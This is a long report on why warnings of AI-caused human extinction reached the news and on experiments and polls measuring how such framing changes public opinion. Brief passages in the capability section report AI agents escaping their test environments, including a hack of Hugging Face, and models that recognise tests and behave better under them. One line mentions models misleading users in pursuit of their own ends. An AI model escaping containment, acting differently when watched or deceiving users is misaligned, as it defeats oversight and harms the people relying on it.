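The typical researcher in AI Impacts' surveys put the risk at 5 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, while extinction warnings were moving onto the front pages, so a change in expert opinion doesn't explain why the press took them up. Commentators have suggested other reasons: bad news attracts readers, the warnings help to sell AI, wealthy donors pay to spread them, and AI has become more capable and more worrying.

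Any explanation also has to fit the timing. The warnings drew heavy attention in 2014, spring 2023 and September 2026, but seem to have drawn less in 2024.

### Bad news and clicks

The best evidence that gloomy headlines attract readers comes from Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these trials, run between January 2013 and April 2015. They kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines and used the word-counting program LIWC to find the positive and negative words.

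In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. Both are relative changes, and the average click rate was only 1.39 per cent. If Upworthy showed such a headline 100,000 times, it would get about 1,390 clicks, and one more negative word would bring about 32 more.

Other differences between headlines can matter much more. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) reproduces two Upworthy headlines for the same story, with click rates of 12.3 and 5.5 per cent. The more successful headline contained a negative emotion word and the other a positive one, but by Robertson and colleagues' estimate, those two words would account for only a few per cent of a gap of more than 100 per cent.

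Robertson and colleagues predicted that words associated with fear, the emotion most relevant to extinction, would increase clicks, but these words slightly reduced clicks. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and those associated with anger made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and clicking is private. That would fit Jacob Coxon's warning, which spread mainly through reposts. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the finding in its title and adds that such sharing would give journalists a reason to write more negative articles.

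The Upworthy trials also compared different headlines for the same story, not different stories. They suggest that an editor already covering an extinction warning would attract slightly more readers with a gloomy headline, but they don't show that the warning would attract more readers than a review of a new phone. Only about 3 per cent of AI articles in North America mentioned existential risk, which would be hard to explain if readers found the subject irresistible.

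Karl Bode, the technology writer who attacked the September coverage, argues more specifically that doom stories let news organisations chase clicks "without actually challenging wealth and power". If he is right, they should run more stories about extinction than about what AI companies are doing to society, but the counts up to 2024 show the reverse.

Readers' taste for bad news doesn't explain the timing either, because they had it long before 2023. Stronger competition for clicks might help explain why headlines in general became more negative between 2000 and 2019, but it would produce a gradual rise in coverage of extinction warnings rather than three bursts with a lull between the last two.

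### Whether the warnings are advertising

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, gave the marketing explanation its best-known term, "criti-hype". In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), he used it for criticism that accepts and spreads a company's exaggerated claims about its product. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives the example of Meta, Facebook's owner, which tells investors that it is astonishingly good at making people buy things. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this supposed power a "mind-control ray". Even a hostile-sounding warning that Meta can control people's minds gives investors who believe it a reason to buy shares.

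Vinsel complained mainly about the critics. In a 2024 essay, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he objected that scholars who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet. Journalists have the same weakness. On a Vice podcast about criti-hype and AI doom, the presenter described criti-hype as something "we're often fond of here at Motherboard", Vice's technology site.

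By the autumn of 2026 people were using "criti-hype" for a different accusation, that the industry exaggerates its own dangers on purpose. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) describes criti-hype as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. He suspects that a new "catastrophe" may just mean a stock market listing is coming, and that companies are seeking regulation that would raise their rivals' costs. David Sacks, the White House adviser, had made the charge about regulation earlier, in remarks reported by 404 Media. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted to frighten officials into writing rules that suited it.

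Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in a *Fortune* commentary, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". He accepts that the risks may be real. But AI companies have spent enormous sums on a business that is still speculative, so they need people to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails." He regards the warnings as part of the sales pitch whether or not the people giving them intend that.

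Serazio's own research suggests a limit to this effect. He studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. The commercials showed AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If companies believed that fear of extinction attracted ordinary customers, they would probably have used it in their commercials. Investors are a more plausible audience, but an investor who takes the warning seriously also has to consider that governments might halt the business.

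Coxon has a fairly strong answer to the charge of deliberate marketing. He told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and that he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which is also considering a stock market listing. He could therefore benefit if his warning made investors value the whole industry more highly. But he had accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to raise its share price.

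Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, had more to lose. In a post that Zeteo reproduced, he said he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. He added that he and his colleagues were frightened, and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo asked whether they would still feel that way when Anthropic's listing brought in billions. It's a fair question, because people can promise to give up money without yet having to do it. Coxon's evidence is better in this respect, since he did leave without the shares.

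Anthropic responded to Coxon with reassurance. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic seems to have treated the warning more as an accusation to answer than as good publicity. But the spokesperson also mentioned AI's "unprecedented risks", so the company was not trying to avoid the subject.

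People who have left the industry sometimes have a financial interest too. Axios pointed out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had usually worked there for years and presumably owned their shares by then. The policies that some people who give these warnings want are more telling, because they would ruin the companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has asked for an indefinite worldwide halt. Stephen Hawking also gave his warning eight years before ChatGPT was released.

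The marketing explanation fits September 2026 well, because Anthropic was planning a stock market listing. It is weaker for 2024, when AI companies were also raising money but coverage of extinction seems to have declined. It also explains only why companies might issue warnings. Editors, who ignore most of what companies would like to see in the news, have their own reasons for printing them.

### Donors, fellowships and influencers

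Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose techlash research is discussed above, believes organised campaigners are responsible for much of the coverage. She writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, where her articles include "Panic-as-a-Business is Expanding". Much of the money she writes about comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them consider AI a threat to humanity. She has said that reporters covering AI Impacts' surveys should mention the organisation's links to this movement.

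In one headline, she states that effective altruists funded the "AI existential risk" ecosystem with half a billion dollars. That total covers a whole field, including grants for technical research, which don't produce news coverage. The grants that pay for journalism are a better test of her argument, and they are much smaller.

The best-known recipient is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, announced $575,000 for Tarbell's fellowship and Training for Good, the organisation then running it. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, which reproduces the funder's record, dates the grant to September 2023 and gives the amount as $999,000 after an update in February 2025. Open Philanthropy placed the grant under "growing and empowering the community of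 people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", so it hoped for more than better reporting in general.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists other donors to Tarbell, including the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, offered to match donations up to $200,000, according to the fundraising site Manifund.

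The *Washington Examiner*'s "Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue" argues against the Tarbell programme, which had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, at outlets including Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian* and NBC News. The *Examiner* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It also noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, so outside money can keep an AI reporter in a newsroom that is losing other staff.

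Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told the *Examiner* that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell". The centre says its donors have no editorial control and that it doesn't choose fellows for their views. NBC's fellow wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC told readers that the institute partly funded the organisation paying the reporter's salary. Disclosure lets readers judge a possible conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Donors can also influence coverage by paying for more reporters on their preferred subject, without editing any articles.

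The *Examiner*'s own list of articles is weak evidence that the fellowship produces extinction stories. Nearly all the articles are about present harms, such as chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, data security and data centres' energy use. The topic closest to extinction was the tendency of some AI models to mislead users while pursuing their own ends. The review also didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who might write about safety and regulation just as often.

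Sixteen reporters could not have changed the volume of coverage much. If each published two articles a week, they would produce about 1,660 a year. Allaham and colleagues' search of six countries found about 179,000 AI articles in less than three years, or roughly 63,000 a year, so the fellows' share would be under 3 per cent. However, a reporter at Bloomberg or the *Guardian* may influence what others cover.

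Other donors fund journalism with the opposite emphasis. The Ford Foundation gave the Pulitzer Center $525,000 between April 2024 and May 2025 to train 1,000 journalists, with the stated aim of refocusing the policy debate "on real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". If Open Philanthropy's grant is evidence that money tilts coverage towards extinction, Ford's grant, about half as large, is evidence of a tilt towards present harms.

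Campaigners have also reached audiences without going through newsrooms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for people who make online videos and posts. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's effects on society, from automation at work to catastrophe. AI safety groups were also sponsoring posts and working with well-known figures such as the YouTube star Hank Green. The industry campaigns too. According to the newsletter Obsolete, a group called Build American AI hired an agency to have influencers present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Its sister organisation, Leading the Future, was spending millions to defeat candidates who wanted to regulate AI. This spending also makes Sacks's accusation harder to apply to the whole industry, since a large part of the industry is paying to prevent regulation.

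Organised promotion explains press coverage in 2023 better than in any other year. Nonprofits ran both the pause letter and the one-sentence extinction statement. They collected the signatures, wrote the press releases and chose the dates. Without them there would have been fewer stories that spring, even if Geoffrey Hinton had still left Google. The journalism fellowships had little effect, because the Tarbell grant came four months after the extinction statement and the programme was still tiny.

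The link is weaker for September 2026. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. He clearly wanted publicity, but people with news to announce often give exclusives, and it doesn't suggest that anyone was paying him. The months of sponsored videos may have made some viewers more receptive to what he said, but they were also hearing about AI from many other people.

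### A more capable technology

The remaining explanation is that the news changed because AI did. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

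Such rapid progress makes the subject more newsworthy even if the extinction argument is wrong. Finishing 27 hours of programming work doesn't show that a model could or would kill anyone, but reporters no longer have to ask readers to imagine AI doing a skilled person's job. The claim that AI might soon help build its successors has also become an ordinary business story.

Coverage has not grown as steadily as capability, however. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew a tiny fraction of the views that Coxon's did seven months later. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown about fourfold in between. AI also kept improving in 2024, when extinction seems to have been in the news less. Hawking's warning made headlines in 2014, when the best systems could not hold a conversation.

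Sudden, visible events match the bursts of coverage much better. The pause letter came two weeks after GPT-4, when millions of people had already tried ChatGPT. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such incidents about a week apart (PBS, 2026). When *Wired* asked Coxon why his warning had spread when so many similar ones had not, he answered, "I think it's basically a question of timing", and pointed to these escapes. Gizmodo, which quoted the interview, was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what it considered old news.

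Coxon's explanation of his own success is only an opinion, but it has some independent support. Reporters could check that the incidents, such as the hack of Hugging Face, had happened, while Hawking had warned about machines that did not yet exist.

In explaining his resignation, Coxon also pointed to changes in the technology. He told Axios that models now recognise when someone is testing them, which was once science fiction but had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This worries researchers because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would lead it to cut corners later.

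The other half of this explanation, that more senior people began to speak out, is less convincing on its own. The heads of the leading AI companies had already signed the extinction statement in 2023. Coxon was fairly junior, and the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that he was not the first to leave the industry over safety. The change in 2026 was how quickly current employees, including Hubinger, publicly agreed with him.

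### Which explanations can be true together

Three of the four explanations fit together because they apply to different stages of a story. Changes in the technology alarmed employees and gave reporters something to describe. Campaigners turned some of those fears into letters, which famous people signed and which were released on a planned date. Readers' interest in bad news then affected how editors worded the headlines and perhaps how widely people shared them. That interest hardly changed from year to year, so it doesn't explain why coverage rose, but it probably helped each new warning spread further. The techlash also contributed, since by 2023 both reporters and readers were used to thinking badly of technology companies.

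Only Serazio's version of the marketing explanation is compatible with the other explanations. If Coxon and Thomas were truly frightened, their posts were not a planned advertisement, and the shares Coxon gave up make the fear more believable. Investors could still have concluded from the posts that Anthropic had built something very valuable, and a company might welcome a warning it did nothing to arrange.

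Donors can pay to publicise real dangers as well as imaginary ones, so readers can't tell from a list of Tarbell's funders whether AI agents hacked Hugging Face. The list does give them a reason to ask which other stories the same newsroom could have covered if someone had offered to pay for them.

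## Experiments on how extinction framing changes what readers think

Critics of extinction coverage say it draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Researchers have tested this by showing people headlines about extinction and then asking them to rate various risks. The headlines made people slightly more worried about extinction, but did not reliably make them less worried about present harms. Longer articles and videos seem to change opinions more, but researchers measured the changes straight away, and the changes may not last.

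### The distraction claim

Extinction warnings could distract from AI's existing harms even if the people giving them are sincere. Lennard (2026) makes this argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, which The Intercept published in September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She leaves open whether Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk believed their own warnings, but argues that such warnings give them a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with the damage that AI is already known to do. She finds the timing suspicious because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. A debate about whether AI will destroy or save humanity leaves out both subjects, along with AI's use in war.

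Lennard is mostly describing politics rather than what readers think. Her claim would hold if officials spent the year discussing superintelligence and never addressed electricity bills, even if voters who feared extinction were still furious about data centres. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) similarly warns that the threat of apocalypse serves to "misdirect both opposition and regulation". Lennard's point about timing is weaker, because the executives spoke up in the week after a junior employee's resignation had gone viral, so the data centre protests may not explain the timing.

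*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two steps. The talk must first cause something, such as more investment in AI, which must then take attention away from those harms. Either step can fail. For example, investment and fear both grew after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT may have caused both. But the paper accepts that extinction talk could distract people if it is abstract, covers only systems that don't exist yet and openly plays down current harms.

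### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test on readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

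Hoes and Gilardi assigned people at random to four groups. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits, each through five headlines with their opening text. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

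Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all the questions.

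The table shows how the group that read extinction headlines differed from the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
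| The same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate risks | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
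| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings of immediate risks went up when readers saw extinction headlines, though only one of those increases was clearly more than chance. If the headlines had distracted readers from immediate risks, the ratings should have fallen. Perhaps any gloomy news about AI makes people a little more suspicious of it in general.

The exception in the second experiment deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may see a biased hiring program as a smaller problem. But the effect did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one of each kind.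 Calculations from the published figures indicate that the third experiment's results would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales.

Another problem is that the impact ratings are a poor guide to what participants think is at stake. On average, they rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about the same, although the question told them to assume that the outcome had happened. Few people can really think that a catastrophe for all humanity would matter no more than misinformation, so some participants probably let their doubts about whether it would happen affect their answers.

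Every group, including the people who had just read about extinction, rated immediate risks above existential ones on both capability and likelihood. The five headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of causing existential risks by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Months of heavy coverage could have a larger effect, and might then reduce other worries, which the headlines did not.

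### Editors, funders and legislators

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to readers. It doesn't test Lennard's version, because participants could rate every risk highly, while editors and foundations have to choose which risks to cover or fund. Participants also read what the researchers gave them, whereas someone at home who spends ten minutes on a story about extinction may never open the one about the local reservoir.

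In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that talking about long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats funding, regulation and institutional agendas as open questions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

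In late 2023, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for members of that movement, looked at whether that spring's extinction warnings had distracted institutions. The writer, who worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction, compared several indicators from before and after the warnings, including new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants.

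Most of the indicators showed no sign of distraction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The British government's AI summit that November was an exception, since three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

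The writer also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies), searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3.

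These estimates are weak evidence, as the writer conceded. They are valid only if nothing else drove both kinds of search, and they imply, implausibly, that interest in extinction slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who works on extinction risk. Foundations take months to approve grants, so the August figures may reflect decisions made before the warnings. The larger problem is that interest in almost everything about AI grew in 2023, so present harms could have received more attention than in 2022 but still less than they would have without the extinction statement.

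Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said after Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought events had supported neither the claim that individuals were distracted nor the claim that groups lobbying governments were. He also thought campaigners on safety and campaigners on present harms had helped each other since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. He wrote this in 2025, so it isn't evidence about September 2026.

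The forum writer concluded that the argument over distraction is mostly a disagreement about the risk itself. Time spent on the danger is hardly a distraction if AI has a real chance of killing everyone, but even a short article is a waste if it has none. This explains why the argument is so hard to settle, but people who think both dangers are real still need to know whether one is crowding out attention to the other.

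### Frightening words and frightening pictures

AI researchers have long complained about pictures of the Terminator above articles on ordinary software. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such pictures matter, using an experiment in a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020.

Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read that AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", wording close to Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning. A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. Each person also saw pictures of Siri and Alexa, of friendly robots, or of the villains from *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no pictures.

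Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. A randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more favourable than a randomly chosen reader of the frightening one about 55 per cent of the time. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, and neither sentence on its own made a reliable difference from that average. People who read both averaged 2.55.

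The pictures had no reliable effect by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the hopeful sentence and saw Siri and Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the frightening one and saw the film villains. These were the most extreme of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, so chance probably widened the gap. Still, the result suggests that a picture of the Terminator lowers support more above an article about extinction than above one about hospital software. Bingaman and colleagues measured support immediately after people read a single sentence, and they suggest that a full news story might have a stronger effect.

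### Whole articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, tested real news items. In December 2022 it surveyed 500 American and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50, before and after they read an article or watched a video about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Afterwards, 40 per cent of them ranked AI higher on their list of likely causes of extinction or listed it for the first time.

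This is a much larger change than Hoes and Gilardi found, but the design was weaker because it had no control group. People who estimate the risk, read a warning about it and then answer the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers want. The 40 per cent also counts only people who moved AI up their list. If some people changed their lists at random, the upward moves would count as successes and the downward moves would not offset them.

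In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* raised people's average estimate the most, by 11 percentage points, while a Fox News article raised it by about 4. Average concern, rated separately on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the item.

The observatory concluded that warnings work better when they come from outlets people trust. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with under two-thirds for Fox News. But the items differed in length, argument and speaker as well as outlet, and groups of 50 are too small to rank them reliably. A Fox News video raised people's estimates about as much as the *Economist* article did. A commenter on the first study noted that the survey panel leans heavily towards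 Democrats, which could explain much of the distrust of Fox.

Another experiment compared positive and negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The negative message increased support for regulation, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The source might matter more for extinction warnings, because readers can't check the claim and have more reason to rely on the speaker.

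A May 2024 study had a proper control group and used a longer text than Bingaman and colleagues did. About 3,000 Americans took part. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read one on its risks, and the control group read only a definition. The negative article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. On seven-point scales, it lowered expectations of AI's effects on people's lives by 0.80 points and support for developing AI by 0.67, and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. It also made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates. The positive article raised support for developing AI by only 0.24.

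The negative article was mainly about everyday harms. Stories about schools and jobs might therefore turn readers against AI more effectively than stories about extinction, though nobody in this experiment read about extinction alone. The effects may be somewhat inflated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with an article, but they couldn't apply the same rule to the control group, which had no article. The people left in the two article groups were probably more patient than those in the control group.

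A more recent experiment included texts openly about catastrophe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that journalists describe AI in human terms, as a system that "thinks" or "decides". They surveyed 815 Americans between January and May 2026, before and after a long reading task. Most read neutral explanations of AI with or without such wording. A separate group of 97 read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

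The human-sounding wording had little or no effect on opinions about losing control of AI, the value of safety testing or AI's overall effect on society. The Doomsday packet changed opinions substantially and led people to describe a chatbot in more human terms when they later wrote about one. Critics of the 2023 pause letter had feared that talk of powerful digital minds would mislead people about chatbots. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the critics were right to worry about the argument as a whole, but that changing a few verbs would make little difference.

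The Harvard audience mentioned earlier for its high estimates of AI risk got far more exposure than any of these readers. At an event lasting about an hour, Nate Soares gave a talk based on his book, and a moderator then put objections to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 people's answers from before and after. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people were choosing from broad ranges, and most chose the same range both times. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

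Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. The groups were tiny, the event had no control group, and Soares wrote the paper with the event's moderator. Still, the pattern is plausible, because people who have heard an argument many times have less to learn from hearing it again.

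Greater worry doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They think people avoid dwelling on death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs. If they are right, campaigners against extinction risk have a practical reason to keep these harms in the news.

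### One reading, and readers who already know

Nearly all these experiments measured the effect immediately after a single reading or viewing, whereas people who follow the news see the same warning repeatedly. Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half the size of such effects lasted. At that rate, its increase of 6.8 percentage points would shrink to about 3.4, but it never questioned its participants again.

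Several samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Hou and colleagues also excluded anyone who got more than two of nine reading questions wrong. Such participants read more carefully than most people, so the results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary article.

Experiments can instead understate the effect of extinction framing when participants already know the message. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of people who named AI without prompting as a likely cause of extinction rose from about 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, and was 24 per cent in a later survey of 300 people. If many people in a control group have already heard that AI could kill everyone, comparing them with people who have just read it again measures only the effect of one more warning. An experiment from late 2026 could therefore find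 almost no difference even if September's coverage had changed many people's minds.

Researchers have also mostly asked how worried people are, not what they understand. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, about one in eight of which used survey experiments. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Hou and colleagues' reading questions checked whether people had followed the articles, not whether they knew how AI works.

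An exception is FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which tested different definitions of AI rather than news stories. Afterwards, 21 per cent of participants said their understanding had changed. The two best definitions made people more likely to grasp that AI detects patterns in data and less likely to think of it as conscious. None of the experiments on extinction warnings asked readers to explain why a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, so a participant could have become much more frightened while still believing that the danger was a chatbot that hates people.

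## Opinion polls and what they show about the influence of the press

Polls show that Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021. But worry about extinction was no more common in April 2026 than in April 2023. By September 2026, it had risen sharply among liberals and stayed the same among conservatives.

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only if they repeat a question in the same words. Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, points out that few have done so for AI.

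According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, then jumped to 52 per cent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent every year since, including in June 2026, when Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults.

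ChatGPT's release and the front-page extinction warnings of 2023 both came around the time of the jump, so the dates can't show which mattered more. The later years are more informative, because "AI 2027", Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the superintelligence statement all made news in 2025, yet Pew's figure barely moved. But Pew asks about daily life, so someone who likes their chatbot and fears a future superintelligence could reasonably choose any answer.

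In April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. That November, YouGov (2023) found 43 per cent. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36 per cent from a survey with the same wording at the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) recorded a rise from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45 per cent in early April 2026.

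The low figure for 2024 fits the idea that coverage affects opinion, since extinction seems to have been in the news less that year. But Americans also felt better about AI in general. In a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). That question doesn't mention extinction. People's answers to YouGov about the end of humanity may partly reflect how they feel about AI in general that year.

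Small changes in the YouGov series could also be due to chance or to the order of the questions. The rise from 37 to 43 per cent is only just larger than the margin of error for two polls of about 1,100 people. In April 2023 the extinction question was the third of three. In April 2026 it was near the end of a long questionnaire, after people had rated their concern about ten other possible effects of AI, such as deepfakes and harmful weapons.

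### Liberals and conservatives

The largest change in the series was among liberals, and it is hard to see in national averages. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61 per cent in September 2026. Among conservatives the share went from 45 to 44 per cent. If a quarter of Americans are liberals, a 19-point rise among them adds only about five points to the national figure, an increase that could easily fail to show up in a single poll.

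YouGov's comparison covers more than three years. Even if YouGov did all its latest interviews after Jacob Coxon's first post on 8 September, the rise among liberals would reflect everything that had changed since 2023, not just one week of headlines.

Other polls suggest that Democrats and Republicans began to diverge well before that week. In August 2023 they were nearly level, with 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans thinking AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report of another YouGov survey. By June 2025 the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI had fallen nine points in two years, while Democrats' concern had grown, according to a Pew analysis that prorevnews (2026) reposted. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026)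 reports a complete reversal between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, as confidence in AI fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans.

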